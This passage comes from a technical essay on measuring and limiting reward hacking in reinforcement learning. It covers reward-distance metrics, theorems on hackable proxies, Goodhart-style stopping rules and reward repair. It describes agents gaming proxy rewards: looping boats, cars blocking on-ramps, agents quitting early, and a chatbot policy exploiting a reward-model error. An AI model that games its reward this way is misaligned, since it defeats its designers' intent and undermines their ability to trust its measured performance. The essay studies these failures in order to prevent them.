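where ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of reward A, D is the EPIC distance, and K measures how much more often the optimal policies make some transition than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds in any environment, provided K is large enough for it. It is also very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound falls below 200 only when K·D is less than 0.125. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 40,000.

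Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret, which they measure relative to the range of true returns. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for a transition that the environment never allows. On every transition it does allow, each reward is either 1 or −1, and the two have opposite signs. EPIC includes the impossible transition in its comparison, so the distance between the rewards is close to zero, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other. EPIC's own regret bound still holds, because the 1,000 makes ‖R_A‖ large.

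The lower bound fails for a different reason. One reward function is 0 except for one action in one state, where it is 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves on. A second reward function swaps those two values. Under both, a policy is better the more it uses that action, whatever the dynamics, but EPIC assigns them a positive distance because it does not account for redistribution.

The objection is sound, though its force depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. Gleave and colleagues wanted a comparison that would still hold if the environment changed, and a jump that is impossible today may be possible after deployment. A designer who knows the environment and expects it to stay the same has little reason to count the jump.

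*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which replaces EPIC's random next states with ones from a model of the environment. This matters most for learned rewards, which can give arbitrary scores to transitions unlike any in their training data, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. The paper proved no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues showed that one of DARD's averages can still include impossible transitions.

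| Distance | Needs the dynamics? | Regret result |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | no | upper bound for optimal policies, in proportion to the size of the reward |
| DARD | yes, as a model | none proved |
| STARC | yes, but samples are enough | upper and lower bounds for all policies, in proportion to the range of true returns |

### Do the distances predict what training produces?

In small random environments, these distances correlate fairly well with regret. Skalse and colleagues generated tasks with 32 states and 4 actions, computed regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards, and correlated it with each distance. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Changing how STARC measures length raised its correlation to 0.873. The same kind of change to EPIC could lower its correlation to 0.052, so how a method measures length can matter more than which method is used.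 The experiment used regret for exact optimal policies, so it doesn't test whether the distances predict the result of a training run.

Gleave and colleagues trained policies in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways, measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, and trained nine policies on each. They then repeated the training in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better.

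| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | True return, first maze | True return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
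| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, EPIC cleanly separates the two that work from the two that don't, and the two good ones also work in the second maze. This is much better than the theorems about changed environments guarantee. But four rewards in two clusters can't establish much more, such as whether EPIC could choose between two decent candidates.

Wulfe and colleagues found a case where EPIC ranked two rewards in the wrong order. On a simulated robot arm, a reward fitted to labels led to a return of 82.3, while one learned from comparisons led to only 32.8. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one, but that gap is small for such a large difference in return. A designer who saw only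 the DARD distances would probably have expected both rewards to work. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD does badly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, which is common for robots that act in very short time steps.

Outside small environments, designers have to estimate these distances from samples, which introduces error. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance for rewards on a robot arm, on a scale from 0 to 2. A reward that differed from the true one only by shaping scored 0.90 instead of 0, a random reward scored 1.38, and the reversed reward scored 1.71. The estimates ranked these rewards correctly but were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

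Another problem is that samples usually cover few of the transitions EPIC needs, as Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. They propose a variant that adds further averages to cope with the gaps. They don't use STARC because estimating V can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which the comparison is meant to avoid.

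Even an exact distance would not measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward. EPIC, DARD and STARC are all designed to be unaffected by potential-based shaping, but shaping can determine whether an agent learns a task in the time available. Two rewards at distance 0 can therefore produce very different policies after the same amount of training.

### Small errors everywhere, or only on average

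Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward in the maze table as a trap. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, so under random coverage Mirage measures as closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. Under coverage from an expert, who never goes near the spot, its distance from the true reward is 0.00005. But policies trained on Mirage do about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

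Whether a small error is safe depends on whether it is small everywhere. Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every transition. The discounted number of steps in a run is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the proxy return of any policy is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true return. Training to the optimum on the proxy can then lose at most

2ε/(1 − γ).

Half of this bound allows for the proxy undervaluing the best policy, and the other half for it overvaluing the policy that training finds. The online essay *Bounding Goodhart's Law* derives a similar bound, in which only those two errors matter. The proxy can undervalue states the best policy never visits without doing harm, so a designer who is unsure of a reward is safer guessing low.

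For the boat at γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 9.9, and the only error is the bonus for going to B. The two-sided bound guarantees that the best proxy policy finishes if the bonus is below 0.05. A bonus can't make the proxy undervalue anything, so the bound halves and the limit rises to 0.1. The true limit is 0.2, so the two guarantees are within factors of four and two of it, which is good by the standards of this subject.

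Nobody can check a learned reward on every transition, so developers measure the average error on a sample. That average can be small even when the error on a rare transition is very large. In a comment under the essay, the user abramdemski objects that an optimiser may well choose exactly the states where the error is largest.

For example, suppose the true scores for responses to some prompt run from 0 to 3. A reward model scores all of them correctly except one worthless response, which it scores at 5 instead of 0. The starting policy gives that response once in a million times, so the average error is 0.000005, too small to show up in any test set. Suppose training then uses the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, with β = 0.1. Always giving the worthless response incurs a penalty of 0.1·ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4, which leaves a penalised score of about 3.6. No other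 response can score above 3, so the policy that maximises the penalised score gives the worthless response more than 99% of the time.

Training may never find a response that rare, since it would turn up about once in every 62,500 groups of 16 answers. But this protection comes from the limited search rather than the accuracy of the reward model, and it weakens as training gets longer or the starting policy becomes more likely to produce such responses.

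The factor K in EPIC's regret bound reflects the same problem. Average error on a sample limits regret only if no transition is much more common under the trained policy than in the sample. In the example, the ratio is close to a million. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage, and a mixture of random and expert behaviour did expose Mirage, at a distance of 0.397. But they knew where the flaw was. A designer who doesn't know can widen the coverage but can't be sure that this will expose the flaw.

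### Every distance needs something to measure from

All of these methods compare one reward with another, so a designer needs the true reward, or a stand-in for it, to judge whether a proxy is good. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. A designer who has it in usable form might train on it directly instead of using a proxy.

A designer may need a stand-in for the true reward because the true reward is too sparse to learn from or because each evaluation requires an expert's time. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so the designer can build one stand-in within a known distance of the true reward and then compare any number of candidates with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.03 of the stand-in, the candidate is within 0.08 of the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*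 (2025), a survey, recommends distances mainly for offline evaluation on datasets that include true rewards.

Comparing reward functions is simpler for chatbots when the run ends after one response. Standardising a reward then means subtracting the average score for each prompt, which requires only a few sampled responses and no model of the environment. The distance depends only on how well the remaining scores correlate with those of the reference. It does not cover responses outside the sample.

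When there is no reference reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards by different methods or from different data and looking for clusters, since rewards in a large cluster are more likely to be right. This only helps if the learned rewards have different errors. Reward models trained on the same raters' comparisons will share those raters' mistakes.

A weaker reference, such as a label marking each run as a success or a failure, is often easier to get. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that ask a language model for reward code, train a policy on it and ask for a revision based on the result. One of them, CARD, keeps labeled runs from earlier rounds. Before training on a new reward, it checks whether that reward ranks the successes above the failures. The check doesn't need a number for each transition, but it can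 only catch errors that appear in the stored runs.

Reference rewards can also be wrong. In the same paper, 9 of 67 policies trained on a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned comparable amounts, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In a simulated patient-care task, one policy scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A candidate reward at distance 0 from any of these references would have the same faults.

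## When can a proxy reward never mislead?

A designer who cannot measure how far a proxy is from the true reward might hope for a proxy that never rises while the true reward falls. Such a proxy would be safe however training proceeds and wherever it stops. Skalse and colleagues, in the paper that defined hackable pairs, worked out when such proxies exist. If the policy can be any mixture of behaviours, the only useful ones rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

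### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if no change of policy increases the return under one while decreasing it under the other. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies equal returns when their true returns differ, or different returns when their true returns are equal. A reward that gives every policy the same return is called trivial. It is unhackable with any other reward, but an agent can learn nothing from it.

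A simplification is a special kind of unhackable proxy. It turns at least one strict preference of the true reward into a tie, reverses none, and keeps every existing tie.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed reward for each.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
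| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The proxy that ignores the kitchen is safe because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms the proxy counts. But it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, so it isn't a simplification. The equal rewards in the third row are a simplification of the rewards 1, 1.5 and 2.

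Both safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. With the proxy that ignores the kitchen, for example, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first robot therefore has a higher proxy return than the second, even though its true return is lower.

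### Why two different rewards must disagree

Skalse and colleagues proved that if two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, then either one of the rewards is trivial or they rank all the policies in the set identically (Theorem 1). An open set is roughly a set with some volume, meaning that it includes a policy together with every small change to that policy's action probabilities. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions but nothing about the dynamics.

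Expected return is linear in the visit counts, so each reward defines a direction in the space of visit counts. If two rewards have different directions, then from any policy in the middle of the set of achievable visit counts, some small step leads to a policy with a higher return under one reward and a lower return under the other.

If the angle between the directions is θ degrees, a small step in a random direction raises one return and lowers the other with probability θ/180. At 6°, that is 1 step in 30. The disagreement disappears only at 0°, where the rewards are equivalent.

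A second argument uses no geometry, but it assumes that policies can flip a coin at the start of a run and stick with the result. The two rewards are hackable if they have no best policy in common or no worst policy in common, so suppose they share both. Some third policy might score 60% of the way from worst to best under the proxy, but only 50% under the true reward. Following the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst otherwise scores 55% under both. The third policy therefore scores higher than this mixture under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

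Knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable does little to help predict the outcome of training. The boat's proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, but at γ = 0.9, finishing is the best policy under both.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Idle at A forever | 0 | 0 |
| Leave A with probability 0.01 per step, then finish | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Shuttle between A and B forever | 5.26 | 0 |
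| Finish directly | 10 | 9 |

A boat that shuttles back and forth scores higher on the proxy reward than one that finishes slowly, but lower on the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Training that reaches the proxy's optimum would still produce a boat that finishes.

Ignoring poor policies doesn't solve the problem, even though a good training method will not end on one. Skalse and colleagues show that the policies within any fixed margin of the best also contain an open set. For example, a boat that heads straight for the finish but turns back from B 1% of the time has a proxy return of 9.991 and a true return of 8.983. A boat that idles at A 1% of the time and never turns back has a proxy return of 9.990 and a true return of 8.991. The two rewards also rank these policies in opposite orders, though the true returns differ by only 0.008. Considering only nearly deterministic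 policies fails in the same way.

### If the list of policies is finite

The impossibility result no longer holds when only finitely many policies are possible, such as all the deterministic ones. At γ = 0.9, the proxy ranks the boat's three deterministic behaviours with finishing first, shuttling second and idling last, while the true reward ranks finishing first and the other two equal. No pair is reversed, so the rewards are unhackable. At γ = 0.99, the proxy ranks shuttling above finishing, and the rewards become hackable. The test is informative here because its result changes at the same γ as the proxy's best policy, about 0.951.

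Theorem 2 in the same paper covers any finite set of policies. As first stated, it requires only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. Then, for any reward, there is a second reward that is nontrivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with it. The proof gradually turns the reward's direction until it points the opposite way. This reverses every strict preference, so some preference must become a tie along the way. When a strict preference first becomes a tie, none has reversed yet, and the direction at that point gives the second reward.

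Two later works found that this theorem needs a correction. If there are only two policies, turning their one preference into a tie leaves a trivial reward. A machine-checked Lean 4 proof by audieleon, in the reward-analysis program *goodhart*, shows that the theorem therefore needs at least three policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the full condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, and larger sets can fail it too. On the machine with two buttons, every policy divides the same 10 discounted presses between left and right, so the visit counts all lie on one line. Any reward on that machine gives more for left, more for right or the same for both, so two rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent must rank the policies in opposite orders.

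The correction hardly matters in practice, because most tasks have policies that do not lie on a line. But the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so the designer's proxy may still be hackable.

Simplifications are rarer. One exists whenever no two policies tie under the original reward and the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Ties can rule one out, as with the boat, whose true reward already ties idling with shuttling. A further tie between finishing and either of them would make all three equal.

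In a small example with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of the policies can come from a reward. In each of those 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without making the reward trivial.

For a language model answering one prompt, each deterministic policy is a single response, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly can't be hacked over these policies. But trained models sample their responses, and the impossibility result applies again once sampling is allowed. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model gives them 0, 1 and 10. Always giving the middle response has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1. Giving the best response 20% of the time and the worst 80% has a true return of 0.4 and a proxy return of 2. Switching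 from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable, even though maximising the proxy would select the best response.

### When the map is wrong instead of the reward

Designers who calculate returns before training rely on a model of the environment, and an error in the model can mislead them just as an error in the reward can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two sets of transition probabilities as exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

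Skalse and colleagues' proof does not carry over to models, because expected return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The 2026 paper compares gradients, which show the policy change that raises each return fastest. If the gradients point in different directions anywhere, a small change to the policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other. If they point the same way everywhere, the models rank all policies identically. The argument covers rewards as well as models, so Theorem 1 follows as a special case. On any set of policies with volume, every faulty model is exploitable unless it is trivial or preserves the whole ranking.

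Theorem 2 has no counterpart for finite sets. The paper's counterexample consists of three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so an error in the model could not mislead anyone choosing among them.

The more useful result allows small disagreements. Call two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each model puts the gap between them above ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, write h for 1/(1 − γ), and let δ be the largest error in the transition probabilities (the total variation distance, maximised over states and actions). Then the models cannot be ε-exploitable for any ε at or above

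h − h / (1 + (h − 1)·δ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.83, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 49.7, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a 1% error that was minor at γ = 0.9 can now reverse almost any comparison. The paper shows that the bound is tight by giving a two-state task that reaches it, in which the models disagree about which of two actions carries a 1% risk of permanent failure. A designer who has checked a reward on a map at γ = 0.99 should therefore first ask how accurate the map is.

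### What failing the strict test is worth

Passing the strict test would be a complete guarantee, but the only useful proxies that pass are those equivalent to the true reward. Every other useful proxy fails, whether training on it would go well or badly, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is close to 1 and the designer learns almost nothing from one.

Some rough evidence supports this. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and others trained on hand-built faulty proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem covers only finite tasks, but by its logic all nine proxies would fail the test.

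Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. One problem is that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with a high true return and a low proxy return, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

They nevertheless conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broader human values, so designers cannot safely optimise it. This follows if "safely" means with no possible reversal, however small or unlikely, but it doesn't follow that the losses would be large. It is easier to accept their practical advice to treat a learned reward as a means of producing a policy, and then to validate the policy before deploying it.

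They also suggest two ways to relax the definition. One ignores reversals that lower the true return by less than some ε, and the other counts how many pairs of policies the proxy ranks in the wrong order, ideally weighted by how likely those policies are to come up in training. Later researchers have mostly measured the proxy against a policy the designer already has instead.

### Correlation under a reference policy

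Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this into a definition. A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy could be a model of ordinary human driving, for example. They call a proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

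This excludes the reverse of the true reward, which nobody would call a proxy, and ignores harmless reversals. It also gives sensible results for the boat when the base policy chooses its moves at random. At γ = 0.9, the best proxy policy finishes, so the proxy is not hackable. At γ = 0.99, the best proxy policy shuttles forever and gets a true return of 0, while the base policy gets 9.5, so the proxy is hackable.

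Yet the correlation at γ = 0.99 is 0.99. The random boat rarely repeats the trip from A to B, so the bonus barely changes its rewards. Training can therefore have the worst possible result even when the correlation under the base policy is high.

What the correlation does provide is a limit on how much can go wrong for a given amount of change. Measure each gain over the base policy in average reward per step, discounted as usual, and in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

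true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy. To compute it, take the ratio of the new policy's share of visits to the base policy's share for each state and action, average the ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. The bound assumes that the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

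Splitting the proxy into two parts makes the formula easier to understand. In standard units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². The error averages zero under the base policy. A policy that visits states with large errors more often can raise that average, but by no more than √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

For the boat at γ = 0.99, shuttling gains 0.40 standard deviations on the proxy, and χ² is about 38. The error term is then 0.87, so the proxy gain is no evidence of a true gain. Training to maximize the proxy gain minus this term would keep the random policy instead of switching to shuttling.

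The bound becomes useless for rare behaviour. If a chatbot always gives a response that the base policy gives one time in a million, χ² is about a million. Even with r = 0.99, the proxy gain would have to exceed 141 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true gain.

A designer can estimate r before training from samples of the base policy, given true labels for them. The proxy gain and χ² depend on the policy that training produces, so the guarantee is available only during training. Before then, the designer has only a suggested strength for the penalty, proportional to √(1 − r²).

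Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked a motorway on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. In a glucose simulator, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political consequences of lockdowns. A robot watering tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler that made them all look watered. For a chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true return from five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

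| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities (KL) | Penalty on visits (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

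All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on each without a penalty produced a policy that did worse than the base policy. A test that required only a positive correlation would have passed all five. These environments were already known for reward hacking, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that passing such a test does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

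The penalty on visits worked much better. The usual penalty for language models, KL divergence, compares action probabilities. In the glucose task, a slightly lower dose at every step is a small change by this measure, even though the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot whose run ends after one response, but not for an agent that takes many steps. However, the table shows the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer could not select this way without measuring the true return. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the chatbot on its stand-in for the true reward, because they found that a chatbot optimised enough could hack that too.

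Correlation can also mislead because it averages over all behaviour, while training selects for the extremes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus random error. If the error is normally distributed, selecting for high values of the measure does little harm. If large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. A designer is unlikely to be able to tell from a few thousand samples which kind of tail the error has.

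### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it describes a common pattern in which the true return rises and then falls while the proxy return keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this pattern with the same picture of policies as points and rewards as directions.

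The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy reaches a face when the probability of some action falls to zero. Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle θ between the two rewards is below 90°, the true return also rises until the path hits a face. The path then has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true return. The same can happen at each further face.

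For example, suppose the proxy reward points straight up and the true reward points 60° to the right of it. Each unit of upward movement raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by 0.5. The path then hits a face, where each unit of movement goes 0.6 up and 0.8 to the left. Per unit of movement along this face, the proxy return rises by 0.6 but the true return falls by 0.39. If the true reward had been only 20° from the proxy, the true return would have risen by 0.29 per unit on the same face.

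This angle is a version of the STARC distance. The angle between the boat's true and proxy rewards, computed using visit counts for its four moves, is 20° at γ = 0.9 and 134° at γ = 0.99.

This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle is at most θ. Training should stop at the first step for which

(increase in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin(θ)·‖R‖,

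where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward without the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies. In the example the rate on the face is 0.6. This is below sin 60° = 0.87, so training stops there, but it is above sin 20° = 0.34, so with the smaller angle training continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that whenever the rate is below the threshold, some reward within the angle θ would lose from the step, and that above the threshold none would. If the rate only ever decreases during training, as it does when training follows the steepest path, the rule also gives the best worst-case result of any stopping point on that path.

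Experiments to test this used grids, random environments and branching trees with up to a few hundred states. Blending pairs of random rewards gave proxies at various distances from the true reward, for a total of 30,400 cases. In 19.3% of them, the true return fell from its peak as optimisation increased. The falls were less severe for short-sighted agents (those with a lower γ).

By Theorem 1, nearly all of these pairs are hackable, so the strict test would have failed almost every case, although only 19.3% showed a fall. That figure is not an estimate for real proxies, because nobody chooses rewards by blending random numbers, and it includes even the smallest falls.

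With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented the fall in true reward in every case. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall. If the angle is larger than the designer believes, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

Commenters on the post that introduced the work, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, asked where the angle would come from. One argued that real failures happen because a proxy that was accurate in familiar conditions breaks down completely in new ones. For example, when the British paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the payment no longer had any connection to its aim. One of the researchers accepted much of this in a reply. The angle gives equal weight to every state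 and action, so rewards that seem close in ordinary behaviour may be far apart by this measure. Many of the numbers the method needs are also hard to estimate.

Another commenter expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In a platform game where the proxy rewards moving right, early training also makes the character more likely to fall into a pit, so a rule that guards against a hidden reward for falling would stop before the first jump. Someone replied that a small angle excludes such a reward. Both are right, so the rule's usefulness depends on whether anyone can justify a small angle. Chatbot designers also face the problem that training a neural network may not follow anything like the steepest path through visit counts.

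### Repairing a proxy against a reference policy

A designer can try to correct a proxy where it goes wrong instead of asking whether it is safe. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy, ask people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and learn a correction to add to the reward of each transition. They then train on the corrected reward and repeat.

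When the proxy ranks two runs incorrectly, the method lowers the reward of the worse run and leaves the preferred run's reward unchanged. It keeps the correction near zero when the ranking is already correct. Suppose people compare a boat that shuttles between A and B with one that finishes, at γ = 0.99. Both runs include the trip from A to B, so penalizing that trip would also lower the preferred run's reward. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the return from B to A, which is where a potential-based bonus would put it.

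Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that training finds an optimal policy and that the corrected reward agrees with every human comparison. It also assumes that the people comparing runs never make mistakes, compare every run that either policy can produce, and judge each run by how far its choices fall short of optimal ones. The corrected reward and the true reward are therefore unhackable, but only relative to a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. This is a very weak form of unhackability because it compares the trained policy with only one alternative and does not cover what further training on the corrected reward would produce.

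On the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative within the available number of comparisons, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four. It still did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised. The comparisons came from a simulation that added noise to the true reward, so they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. Each setting had only three training runs.

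Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained for longer on the finished rewards. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the glucose task it eventually got worse, so the repaired reward still had a fault that the earlier, shorter rounds of training had not exposed.

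## Does a known exploit pay more than the task?

A designer who has a particular exploit in mind can test for it directly. The designer lists behaviours that would count as failures, calculates the proxy return of each, and compares it with the return of the intended behaviour. This test is much narrower than asking whether the proxy is hackable, which is true of almost every useful proxy.

If an exploit gets more proxy reward than every acceptable behaviour, the policy that maximises the proxy is unacceptable. If it gets less, the designer has ruled out that exploit but has learned nothing about exploits they haven't listed.

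### Looping against finishing

A boat that shuttles between A and B forever earns 1 on every second move, so its proxy return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). A boat that goes straight to the finish earns 1 + 10γ. The two returns are equal when 10γ² + γ − 10 = 0, so shuttling has the higher return once γ exceeds about 0.951.

| γ | Shuttling | Finishing | Smallest finish reward that makes finishing pay |
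|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.96 | 12.8 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 10.9 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 11.0 | 499.7 |

A designer who raises γ from 0.95 to 0.96, perhaps to make the boat plan further ahead, changes the best policy without changing the reward code. Raising the finish reward to 50 gives finishing a higher return than the exploit at γ = 0.99, but not at γ = 0.999.

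A time limit can also change which policy is best. Suppose each run lasts at most 100 moves, with no discounting. Finishing directly earns 11 and shuttling to the end earns 50, but the best policy earns 60 by shuttling for 49 laps and then finishing on the last move. A designer who compared only finishing directly and shuttling to the end would miss this policy.

If a task has no randomness, the designer can search for loops instead of guessing them. When the rewards around a cycle of states add up to more than zero, repeating that cycle earns more reward than any run that ends, provided γ is close enough to 1. Standard shortest-path algorithms can find such a cycle without listing every cycle. Someone still has to check whether it is an exploit, because some tasks, such as robot walking, require repeating a cycle with positive total reward.

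### Quitting early and standing still

Designers often add a small penalty per step to encourage speed. With a penalty of 0.01 and a limit of 500 steps, an agent that wanders until time runs out loses 5, while reaching the goal earns only 1. If the agent can end the run by falling into a pit on the first step, it loses just 0.01.

Quitting earns less than reaching the goal if the goal is at most 100 steps away, since reaching it on step t earns 1 − 0.01t. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the limit is 70 steps.

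The danger is greater early in training. Suppose the agent takes 50 steps when it finds the goal and wanders for all 500 when it doesn't. If it succeeds with probability p, trying earns 0.5p − 5(1 − p) on average, which beats quitting only when p is above 0.907. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten would still earn more by dying at once. Training could therefore settle on quitting even though the best policy reaches the goal. This exploit exists only if the agent can end a run early.

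Bonuses for survival have the opposite problem. An example in the documentation of audieleon's program *goodhart* gives a simulated robot a reward of 1 per step for staying alive and 0.5 per unit of speed, minus a small penalty for effort. At γ = 0.99, standing still earns about 100 in total. Walking at speed 1 earns about 1.5 per step until the robot falls. Walking therefore earns more in total only if the robot falls less than about once in 200 steps, and a robot still learning to walk will fall more often than that.

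### Eight checks on driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 published papers on training cars to drive.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | rewards for how to drive instead of for outcomes, with no guarantee about the best policy |
| Wrong preferences | a run that people agree is worse earns more |
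| Wrong risk tolerance | the reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
| Learnable loophole | trained agents repeat an undesirable behaviour that the reward encourages |
| Missing attribute | no term covers an outcome that matters |
| Redundant attribute | two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | the designer tuned the reward until the trained agents did well |
| Incomplete description | the paper omits the discount factor, the conditions that end a run or similar details |

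Failing any of the first four identifies a fault in the reward. Failing any of the others is only a warning.

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, with rewards that encouraged habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, mostly by writing to their authors. Eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated the bonuses from the true reward or discussed whether the bonuses preserved the best policy.

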